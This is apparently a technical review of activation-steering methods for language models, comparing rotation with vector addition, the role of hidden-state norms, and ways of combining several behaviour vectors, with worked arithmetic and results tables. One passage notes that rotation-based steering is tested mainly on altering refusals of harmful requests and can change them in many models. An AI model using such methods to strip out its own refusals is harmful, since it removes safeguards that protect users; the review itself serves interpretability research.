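An ordinary strength $a$ is hard to compare between models because it fixes neither the angle nor the norm of the steered hidden state. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states had an average norm of about 1,640. The mean concept score was 0.74 at a strength of 1,500 and 0.90 at 3,000. Doubling the strength therefore turned a typical hidden state only about 16 degrees further, although the added vector was then almost twice as long as the original hidden state.

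### The same angle by rotation and by addition

For a hidden state with $r = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, and a target score of $g = 0.7$, the part along $s$ starts at 1 and the part outside $s$ at 9.95. Rotation raises the first to 7 and shrinks the second to 7.14, about 72% of its original size, to keep the norm at 10. Addition reaches the same angle with a strength of 8.75, but it leaves the part outside $s$ unchanged and raises the norm by about 39%.

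The last row of the table shows the readout of a second feature, whose readout direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with $s$. The component of the hidden state orthogonal to $s$ initially contributes 2 to this readout.

| | Before | Rotation | Addition | Addition, rescaled to norm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part along $s$ | 1 | 7 | 9.75 | 7 |
| Part outside $s$ | 9.95 | 7.14 | 9.95 | 7.14 |
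| Norm | 10 | 10 | 13.9 | 10 |
| Readout of the second feature | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

After normalisation, the rotated hidden state is identical to the one produced by addition, so the next layer receives the same input from both. In that input, interference from $s$ in the second feature's readout rises from 0.4 to 2.8, and the contribution from the rest of the hidden state falls from 2 to 1.4. Features at right angles to $s$ get no interference from it but still shrink to 72% of their original size. Rotation therefore still has side effects on other features, and any advantage over an addition that reaches the same angle must arise later in the network.

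### Angular, Spherical and Selective Steering

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a catalogue and test suite for steering methods, classifies three methods as geodesic, meaning they move hidden states along a sphere.

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the hidden state within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane is the difference of means for the behaviour, and the other is the first principal component of the corresponding directions from all layers. The method turns the part of the hidden state inside this plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. It is applied after each normalisation step, so it changes the inputs to the attention and MLP layers without directly editing the residual stream. It also avoids tuning a strength for each layer, which is awkward with addition because hidden-state norms grow with depth. Vu and Nguyen point out that addition before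 normalisation is a rotation of less than 180 degrees, and that removing a direction from the hidden state is a rotation to 90 degrees. An adaptive version rotates only hidden states that already align with the behaviour.

Rotating a hidden state within a fixed plane leaves its components at right angles to the plane unchanged, but this also limits how far the rotation can raise the concept score. If the part of the hidden state in the plane has length 3 and the whole state has length 10, no rotation within the plane can raise the score above 0.3. The rotation also changes other features that overlap with the plane. Much of the testing of such methods focuses on refusals of harmful requests, which rotation can alter in many models, but not equally well in all of them. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that a rotation altered refusals more effectively than a matched addition.

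You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, instead rotate each hidden state directly towards $s$. With $\theta$ as the angle between them and $\hat h$ as the hidden state divided by its norm, the new state is

$$h' = r\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat h + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s\right)$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the angle to cover. In the example with $c = 0.1$, reaching a score of 0.7 takes $t = 0.46$. A gate sets $t$ separately for each token. It compares how well the hidden state matches $s$ and $-s$, which amounts to computing $\delta = -\tanh(\kappa c)$, and rotates only if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Hidden states that already point towards $s$ stay as they are.

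You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored written answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, as judged by two other models.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice, average | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| | Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 49.7 |
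| | Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| | Contrastive activation addition | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| | Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 77.8 |

You et al. attribute rotation's advantage over additive steering to preserving the norm. They found that the average norms of hidden states for true and false answers differ by less than 1% at every layer. This is evidence that the norm does not encode truthfulness, but not that changing it is harmful. Their method also differs from addition in how far it turns each token's hidden state, which could contribute to the advantage. The gate can't explain the whole advantage, since rotation without it still beat the additive methods.

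The fast formula used in Angular Steering, as printed in *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026), preserves the norm of the hidden state. Dang and Ngo argue that it does not, and that this causes incoherent text in small models. Suppose a hidden state has coordinates $(0, 3)$ in the plane and a part of length 4 outside it, for a total length of 5. At a setting of 0 degrees, the formula returns $(3, 0)$ in the plane and the same outside part, so the total length is still 5. The hidden state changes even at 0 degrees because the setting is a target angle, not an amount of rotation.

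Selective Steering rotates the hidden state by a fixed amount, and only at layers where the averages of the two training sets have opposite signs along $s$. Tests covered the full circle in steps of 10 degrees in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, never exceeded the paper's limit with Selective Steering but often did with Angular Steering, especially in the smallest models. Norm preservation doesn't distinguish the two methods, so the greater stability presumably comes from rotating by a fixed amount, from steering at fewer layers, or from both. The sign test can reject a layer that separates the two sets very well. For example, a layer with averages of 3 and 5 and hardly any spread would fail because both averages are positive.

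### Which rotation disturbs other features least

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the choice of rotation as an optimisation problem. They fix the norm at one and the concept score at $g$, and look for the new state $x$ that minimises

$$(x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

If steering changes the hidden state by $\delta$, the average squared change in the other features' readouts is $\delta^\top \Sigma \delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $f f^\top$ over their directions $f$. Rotating directly towards the target feature's direction $s$ is provably optimal by this measure if the other features' directions are spread evenly over the sphere. It is also optimal for the worst-affected feature if all other features are nearly at right angles to $s$.

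Direct rotation can be suboptimal when the model uses some directions more than others. Let the axes be the concept direction $s$, a direction that the model uses heavily and one that it hardly uses, and weight squared changes along the last two by 100 and 1. Rotating $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ directly to a concept score of 0.6 gives $(0.6, 0.64, 0.48)$, for a total weighted change outside $s$ of $100 \times 0.16^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 2.57$. The point $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ has the same norm and concept score, but its weighted change is only 0.36 because it leaves the heavily used direction unchanged.

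In practice, Nguyen and colleagues do not know the feature directions, so they estimate $\Sigma$ from hidden states on ordinary text, which also accounts for features that occur together. The method assumes that directions with large values matter most, although a large component may have little influence on the output. The optimised rotation improved only slightly on the direct one, with average accuracy on six general benchmarks differing by at most 0.33 points across four models. They also report a correlation below −0.9 between the calculated damage and benchmark accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but stronger steering increases damage and lowers accuracy, so many measures of disturbance would show a similar correlation.

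### What the norm encodes

Rotation methods usually assume that the hidden state encodes concepts in its direction and not in its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for film review sentiment. For every model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the hidden states, one on those states scaled to unit length, and one on the norm alone.

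Scaling the hidden state to length one changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in all 28 combinations, while the norm alone gave accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the original hidden state, 92.4% after scaling, and 53.4% with the norm alone. The result also held in Gemma-2-9B, where the norm at the last prompt token varies by about 53% of its mean, compared with 6–9% in the other six models, so the norm can vary widely without encoding the concept.

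These are only three kinds of concept, and the norm may reflect other things. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) uses the norm as a signal of how a model's reasoning is progressing. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed either the direction or the norm in middle layers, by vectors of equal length, and measured language-modelling loss and subject-verb agreement. It reports a double dissociation, in which each kind of change did more harm to a different measure. So a norm that carries no information about sentiment can still matter for the model's computation.

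### Steering to the same angle with different norms

Aparin and Gaintseva then steered each of the seven models at a layer three-quarters of the way through the network. They computed each steering direction from 256 pairs of texts and edited the hidden state at every token. To assess side effects, they measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

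Rotation to a target score and addition to the same score gave similar results when the score was low. At high scores, addition had much lower perplexity and usually retained more MMLU accuracy, while average success on the steering task was similar. Rotation achieved the best task results of any method at $g = 0.5$, though.

They next rotated the hidden state to each target score and multiplied the result by $b$ to isolate the effect of the norm. The table shows perplexities relative to the unsteered model and task changes in percentage points.

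| Target score $g$ | Perplexity, $b=0.9$ | $b=1.0$ | $b=1.1$ | $b=1.2$ | Task change, $b=1.0$ | Task change, $b=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At $g = 0.7$, raising the norm by 20% ($b = 1.2$) cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and this was the best of the four values of $b$ in all 70 comparisons. Task results varied by at most about 2.5 points across the values of $b$. In the 70-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 453 times its normal value to 282 times.

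The norm clearly matters, but the factor of 1.8 comes from $g = 0.7$, where the text is badly broken either way. Perplexity there is 151.8 times normal in one case and 83.5 times in the other, which correspond to about 5.0 and 4.4 extra nats of loss per token. The task gain is also smaller at 0.7 than at 0.3, so there is no reason to choose that setting. At 0.3, which gives most of the available task gain, the choice of $b$ hardly matters. The practical benefit is greatest around 0.5, where perplexity falls by 22% but remains six times normal.

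Another experiment kept the concept score and the norm fixed and rotated only the remaining direction $v$. A rotation of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by a further 22–23% on average. Rotating $v$ along directions in which hidden states vary a lot did more damage than rotating it at random, although only two runs tested each kind of rotation. Steering to the same concept score can therefore have different side effects, depending on how the rest of the hidden state changes.

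### How the norm affects later layers

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm of a token's hidden state determines the token's "effective representational capacity". On this view, when the norm is fixed, a strong concept leaves less room for everything else, and increasing the norm restores some of that room.

Normalisation rules out steering by simply multiplying the whole hidden state by a positive number $b$. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that rescaling the input of RMSNorm in this way leaves its output unchanged. Layer normalisation has the same property, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next layer therefore receives the same input at $b = 1.2$ as at $b = 1$, with the steered concept in the same proportion to everything else.

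The norm first matters when a layer adds its output. If $h'$ is the rotated state and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the later writes, the stream contains

$$b\,h' + w_1 + w_2 + \dots = b\left(h' + \frac{w_1}{b} + \frac{w_2}{b} + \dots\right)$$

Multiplying a token's hidden state h by 1.2 before a later write w gives 1.2h + w = 1.2(h + w/1.2). Every normalisation removes the factor of 1.2 outside the brackets, so the rescaling is equivalent to keeping the norm and shrinking every later write at that token to 83% of its size. For example, a perpendicular write of length 2 turns a hidden state of length 10 by 11.3 degrees, but one of length 12 by only 9.5 degrees.

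This suggests a more specific explanation for the harm done by strict rotation. In the example with $c = 0.1$ and $g = 0.7$, rotation shrinks the existing content outside $s$ to 72% of its original size, while later layers keep writing at their usual size. Their writes are then 39% larger relative to that content than in training. Reaching the same score by addition leaves both at their original size, so their ratio stays the same. With rotation, setting $b = \sqrt{1-c^2}/\sqrt{1-g^2}$ restores this ratio. For hidden states that start at $c = 0.1$, $b$ is about 1.0, 1.04, 1.15 and 1.39 for the four target scores.

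The measurements fit the calculation only roughly. The best norm rises with the target score, and $b = 1.2$ slightly worsens perplexity at $g = 0.1$, where the balance needs no correction. But at $g = 0.5$ perplexity is still falling at 1.2, beyond the calculated 1.15. Layers that receive an unusual hidden state may also produce harmful writes, in which case shrinking their writes would help for a second reason.

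The capacity hypothesis could still be true in a weaker form, if "capacity" means how well existing content persists through later writes. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth per model, but one could test this version by repeating the experiment at different depths. The benefit of a larger norm should shrink at later layers and vanish after the last one, because the final normalisation removes differences in norm.

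Restoring the norm after ordinary addition should upset the balance in the same way at high strengths, but in the paper they describe addition with and without this step as very similar. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, they write that restoring the norm worsens generation quality. The paper plots the differences on a compressed scale, which may make a moderate difference look small.

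At large strengths, rotating by a fixed angle led to much higher perplexity than adding a vector and restoring the norm, although both methods preserve the norm and the experimenters had matched their average concept scores. Tokens with very large norms could be one reason. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token often has a far longer hidden state than the others, and many attention heads attend to it by default. If its norm is 100 and its concept score is 0.1, adding a vector of length 8.75 turns it by only 5 degrees. The same addition turns a hidden state with norm 10 and the same concept score by 39 degrees, and a rotation calibrated on such states would turn the first token by 39 degrees too. Leaving the first token unsteered would show how much of the extra perplexity comes from rotating it.

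### Rescaling what the model already computes

Another group of methods changes only the strength of vectors the model already computes. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned one multiplier for each chosen layer and token position. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on two tasks. In one, the prompt gives a false capital for a country and then asks for the capital. The other is the repeated-names task also used to study copy suppression. They trained the multipliers to switch the model between the right and wrong answers, to leave other tokens' probabilities alone, and to change activations in few places.

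Across many training settings, the multipliers balanced the first two aims about as well as learned steering vectors did, with far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, scaling the residual stream after each of the 48 layers takes 912 parameters, while adding a vector at the same places takes about 1.46 million.

Some of these multipliers act on the whole residual stream at one token. Normalisation removes this change in scale before the next layer reads the hidden state, so the multiplier has to work by making later writes at that token relatively smaller or larger, as $b$ does. A negative multiplier also reverses the hidden state. The learned values raised the norm at the token with the correct answer and lowered it at the token with the wrong one. This supports the conclusion that the norm can change behaviour without encoding the concept, at least on these tasks.

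The multipliers transferred less well. In one comparison on the capitals task, where a score of 0 meant that the intervention always switched the answer as intended, steering vectors scored −0.12 on new prompts with the same template and −2.16 on a different template. Fixed multipliers scored −1.57 and −2.66, and multipliers that depended on the current hidden state scored −0.30 and −2.10. All three methods did much worse when only the wording changed. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are small and synthetic and that their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters.

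*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) rescales many directions at once by replacing the hidden state $z$ with $\beta C z$. The matrix $C$, called a conceptor, is a soft filter that keeps the directions in which a concept's hidden states are large and shrinks the others. In a layer-by-layer comparison, this method outperformed two baselines that add a vector to the hidden state. The first adds the average hidden state of the concept's examples, and it gave degenerate results in 58% of configurations. Because it does not subtract an average for contrasting examples, much of the vector has nothing to do with the concept. The second baseline, the difference of means, is a fairer comparison.

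Rescaling a single direction can also change too little of the hidden state to correct an answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, including some whose correct answers go against common sense. Rescaling the component along a "common sense" direction was not enough to switch the answers. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This replacement was made at layer 27, close to the output, where the new hidden state probably already contained the matched question's answer. The result therefore shows that the single direction lacked something necessary, but does not identify what.

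### Reliability across concepts, layers and strengths

Controlling the angle removes one source of variation, since every token reaches the same concept score, but the effect on behaviour still varies. You and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B, a model without instruction training, show how much depends on strength. They steered at layer 24 and scaled the rotation by a factor $\alpha$:

| Rotation strength $\alpha$ | Multiple choice, correct | Written answers, truthful | Written answers, informative |
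|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% |

At full strength, the model gave the most correct multiple-choice answers, but its written answers were mostly uninformative. An evasive reply can count as truthful, so multiple-choice accuracy or truthfulness alone would make the strongest setting look best. The combined score for written answers peaked at 0.5.

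Results also depend on the number of steered layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rotating at three layers instead of one raised the share of informative answers from 63% to 93% but raised multiple-choice accuracy by less than two points. With five layers, multiple-choice accuracy fell below the single-layer result. The combined effect of repeated rotations therefore can't be predicted from a setting that works at one layer.

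Results also differ between tasks. Spherical Steering beat the best alternative by 11 points on COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect, and by 10 points on choosing the right ending for a story. On tests of general knowledge, pronoun resolution and reading comprehension, the gains were at most about 1.4 points. The method may help mainly when the model has the relevant information but ranks the answers badly, although these results don't test that explanation.

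The gate is another reason the rotation's effect depends on the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used the gate with $\kappa = 20$ and $\beta = -0.15$, which leaves unchanged any hidden state with a concept score above about 0.008. For some combinations of concept and model, the gated rotation's effect on neutral text did not reach the size at which the experimenters compared it with addition. Like the sign test in Selective Steering, the gate treats a score of zero as the boundary between having and lacking the concept. If hidden states share a large component that points partly towards $s$, even texts without the concept can have positive scores, which would keep the gate closed. The experimenters did not run an ungated rotation, so their results cannot separate the effect of the gate from that of the rotation.

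Two prompts whose hidden states have the same norm and concept score can respond differently to steering at the same layer and strength, because the states differ in other directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that each prompt has an axis along which the target concept changes and a plane at right angles to it that contains other concepts. Steering activates the target easily in some sectors of the plane and suppresses or delays it in others. Experiments on 100 concepts supported this structure. The difference between examples with and without the concept reveals the plane but not the sectors, so setting the angle and norm exactly still doesn't determine how a particular prompt will respond.

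## Steering several behaviours at once

The simplest way to make a model's answers both concise and expert is to add one steering vector for each behaviour, but each vector also shifts the other's readout. This is the same kind of interference that overlapping features cause inside a model. The cosine between the vectors determines the size of this interference at the layer where they are added, but not how later layers respond to the sum.

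### The arithmetic of two vectors

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be steering vectors of length one with cosine $c$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their strengths. The length of the sum and its projection onto the first vector are

$$\|a_1s_1+a_2s_2\|=\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+2a_1a_2c},\qquad (a_1s_1+a_2s_2)\cdot s_1=a_1+a_2c$$

and the projection onto the second is $a_2+a_1c$. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured cosines between the vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. With both strengths set to 1, two of their pairs compare with an orthogonal pair as follows:

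| Pair | Cosine | Length of sum | Projection onto each vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concise" and "expert" | −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Orthogonal vectors | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| "Casual" and "empathetic" | 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 |

"Concise" and "expert" each lose 45% of their intended shift, while "casual" and "empathetic" each overshoot by 46%. Giving each vector a strength of $1/(1+c)$ corrects both errors by making each projection exactly 1, but the sum then has length 1.91 for the first pair and 1.17 for the second. If side effects grow with the square of the length, the first pair causes about 1.8 times as much disturbance as an orthogonal pair and the second only 0.7 times as much, so positive overlap is an advantage when both behaviours are wanted.

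Adding steering vectors of unequal length causes a different problem, because the longer vector dominates the sum. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest raw difference-of-means vector for a set of personality traits was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with this length ratio are orthogonal, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter. If their cosine is −0.45, the sum's projection onto the shorter vector is $1-0.45\times2.8=-0.26$, so the sum pushes the model away from the shorter vector's behaviour. Scaling both vectors to length one prevents this reversal, but vectors of equal length may still differ in how strongly they affect behaviour.

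### One rotation for several behaviours

ORBIT extends Angular Steering, which rotates a hidden state within a plane, to several behaviours without training:

1. For each behaviour, it constructs a plane. The first axis, $b_k$, is the difference of means, and the second is the main direction in which the differences between paired examples vary.
2. It combines the planes into one space and finds perpendicular axes for that space with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. Two behaviours usually give four dimensions.
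3. At each token, it computes a gate $g_k=\max(0,-h\cdot b_k)$, which is open only if the hidden state points away from behaviour $k$.
4. It adds up the directions $b_k$, weighted by their gates, and scales the result to length one. This gives the target direction $t$.
5. It turns the part of the hidden state inside the joint space to point along $t$, keeping its length, and leaves the rest unchanged.

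An optional "boost" then adds a vector for each behaviour whose gate is open. Like Angular Steering, ORBIT acts after every normalisation step.

The "orthogonal" in ORBIT's full name refers to the axes in step 2. The method does not make the behaviours orthogonal to one another, so "concise" and "expert" keep their cosine of −0.45. It also uses a single rotation in place of a series of rotations, whose result would depend on their order.

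If we ignore the second axes and both readouts start at −1, the rotation turns both to +1. But if "concise" starts at −1 and "expert" at +1, only the gate for "concise" is open. The published algorithm then turns the activation's whole component in the joint space towards "concise", which changes the "concise" readout to 1.17 and the "expert" readout to −0.53, so the token loses the expertise it already had. More generally, step 5 keeps only the length of the original component in the joint space.

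### ORBIT's results

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on five tones and five personality traits in three models. A language model scored each intended behaviour from 0 to 10. The baselines were plain addition and K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier. These are the average scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Behaviours steered | Unsteered | Addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
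| One tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| One trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| Two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Three traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

ORBIT scored highest in every row, although addition was slightly ahead on three tones in the other two models. ORBIT already led by 1.3 points with a single trait, so part of its advantage is unrelated to combining behaviours. It also steers at every layer, while the addition baseline steers at one.

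The boost seems to matter more than the rotation. In a test on pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, ORBIT averaged 2.43 without the boost and 3.51 with it. Addition at zero strength, which should be the same as no steering, scored 2.13.

For "concise" and "expert", the pair with strongly opposed directions, ORBIT's joint rotation raised the concise score from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert score from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging two separate rotations gave 6.13 and 7.69, so the joint rotation added little. Its advantage was larger for empathy and sycophancy, which scored 8.75 and 3.44. None of the simpler combinations raised sycophancy noticeably above its starting value of 1.94.

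An independent comparison by Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, was less favourable to ORBIT. It combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models. On a scale from 0 to 100, ORBIT scored 48.2, plain addition 49.6 and prompting 72.4. ORBIT's advantage over addition therefore does not extend to every kind of behaviour.

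### Weaker behaviour or less coherent text

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) compares several ways of combining two vectors for writing styles, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone. The table shows the coherence of the text and the change in average trait expression relative to steering with one vector. Trait expression and coherence both use a scale from 0 to 100.

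| Method | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

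Subbiah and colleagues describe the loss as at least 15%, but their figures are in points. As a share of the score with one vector, the smallest loss is about 22%.

Much of this loss could occur without interference between the two behaviours. Averaging two orthogonal vectors halves the strength of each. Averaging four reduces each to a quarter of its strength, and the result is half as long as a single vector. This would explain why text steered with averaged unit vectors became more coherent as the researchers added traits, while the traits became weaker.

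Adding both vectors at full strength has the opposite problem. The researchers had tuned each vector to be as effective as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or above. If the two vectors are orthogonal and equally long, their sum is 41% longer than either, so a loss of coherence is unsurprising. Replacing the second vector with a random one of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from the extra disturbance and how much from the second behaviour.

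### The same layer or different layers

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe mixed earlier results on where to add steering vectors. Van der Weij and colleagues had little success summing several vectors at one layer, while Stolfo and colleagues combined two instructions at separate layers in a small test.

Subbiah and colleagues suspect that placing two vectors at separate layers amplifies both and makes the text incoherent, but their comparison is a weak test of placement. They tuned the vectors only at layers 16 and 20. When two traits had the same best layer, the "different layers" method moved one vector down only one layer. When the best layers differed, three of the methods in the table were identical.

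Separate layers do not prevent interference either. Let $F$ be the computation between the two layers. The hidden state after both additions is

$$F(h+a_1s_1)+a_2s_2\;\approx\;F(h)+a_1Js_1+a_2s_2$$

where the matrix $J$ approximates how the layers in between respond to a small change. The overlap that matters is between $Js_1$ and $s_2$, and since $J$ depends on $h$, it can vary between prompts even if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are orthogonal.

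In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) address this by training each new vector on a mixture of ordinary hidden states and ones that earlier vectors have shifted. This improved the trade-off between personality scores and perplexity. For several traits, they left ordinary vectors out of their main comparison because the text collapsed before the traits changed much.

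Kang and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, such as layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering both behaviours at once usually worked less well than prompting, and results varied widely between languages. They conjecture that nearly orthogonal vectors combine better, and note that the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly in later layers. But they added neither vector at those layers, so the overlap may not explain why combined steering worked less well.

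### Is a joint direction the sum of single ones?

Adding steering vectors assumes that the direction for two behaviours together is a combination of their separate directions. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, tested this with eight personality dimensions, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. They had language models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character on every dimension. To find a joint direction for two dimensions, they added each character's scores on both, then took the difference of means between the ten characters with the highest totals and the ten with the lowest.

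They then looked for the combination of the two single directions closest to each joint direction. The residual is the length of what remains, when the joint direction has length one:

| Model | Matching single directions | Unrelated single directions | Random vector as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

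A residual of 0.38 means the joint direction has a cosine of about 0.92 with the best combination. The fit varied between pairs, and the residual for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition was 0.60 to 0.68. Even unrelated directions fitted fairly well in Gemma, which suggests its eight directions share a large common component.

Zai and colleagues conclude that single directions capture part of a joint target but miss some of its structure. The part they miss could also be sampling noise, since each average uses only ten characters. If hidden states change linearly with the scores, the joint direction should be an exact combination of the single ones, given enough data. Extracting the same joint direction from two separate groups of characters would show how large a mismatch to expect from noise alone. Zai and colleagues also did not test whether the fitted combination steers as well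 as the joint direction, so a good geometric fit does not yet show that adding single directions produces the same behaviour.

### Are orthogonal directions enough?

An experimenter can make two vectors orthogonal by replacing $s_2$ with $s_2-c\,s_1$, but this also removes from $s_2$ what the two behaviours share. If the "casual" and "empathetic" vectors overlap because both contain warmth, the new "empathetic" vector may contain less warmth.

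In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made the vectors for the Big Five personality traits fully orthogonal and steered with one at a time. They scored each trait from 1 to 5 and measured the difference between steering up and steering down. In Llama-3-8B with the original vectors, the intended trait changed by 3.1 points on average, and so did the most affected other trait. With orthogonal vectors, the changes were 3.1 and 2.9. In a Mistral model, the largest unintended change fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Fluency also dropped, for example from 4.9 to 3.8 for higher extraversion, although the figures for the original vectors come from an earlier study by the same group.

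Some of these unintended changes may occur because the traits are related in meaning. A more agreeable answer may sound less neurotic to the language model that scores it, whatever happens inside the steered model. Side effects can also be much smaller. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for "nervous" changed the correlated trait "careless" only 18% as much as it changed "nervous", although the vectors for the two traits were not exactly orthogonal.

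Later layers can also make orthogonal vectors interact. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readouts along two orthogonal steering vectors and both start at zero. Raising either readout to 0.8 leaves the neuron inactive, but raising both gives an output of 0.6. Normalisation also makes the vectors interact. If a hidden state of length 10 is perpendicular to two orthogonal vectors, adding one at strength 8 gives the state a cosine of 0.62 with that vector. Adding the second at the same strength lowers that cosine to 0.53.

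The strongest evidence that orthogonality is not enough for steering several behaviours at once comes from Gurgurov and colleagues, whose steering directions mostly had low cosines with one another. They kept the directions fixed and trained gates to set the strength of each vector from the current hidden state. Combined steering scored 49.6 with constant strengths, 64.8 with gates trained separately for each behaviour, and 82.5 with gates trained together. Joint training also included texts that show both behaviours, which may account for part of its gain. But since the directions stayed the same, overlap between them cannot explain the poor results with constant strengths.

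After joint training, the gates tended to be more strongly active together rather than alternating, and they had opposite signs more often. Gurgurov and colleagues also report the length of the combined change divided by the sum of the separate lengths, which rose from 0.74 with constant strengths to 0.79 with joint gates. They take this rise to mean less cancellation, but the ratio is hard to interpret because two orthogonal vectors of equal length give 0.71 without cancelling.

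How two behaviours combine also depends on what the model does without steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 traits, adding both vectors at the same layer. They sorted the pairs by whether both traits remained strong, one dominated or both weakened substantially. Both traits weakened substantially in some pairs, but only where the model shows neither trait strongly without steering. A trait the model already shows does not depend on its vector, so it can survive interference that would weaken a trait produced by steering.

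Orthogonal steering vectors give independent control of two readouts at the layer where they are added, but not of the model's behaviour. To measure what the later layers contribute, an experimenter could apply both vectors at once and compare the effect with the sum of their separate effects, using pairs with different cosines but the same total length. If overlap at the layer where the vectors are added were the main problem, the difference should be close to zero for orthogonal pairs.
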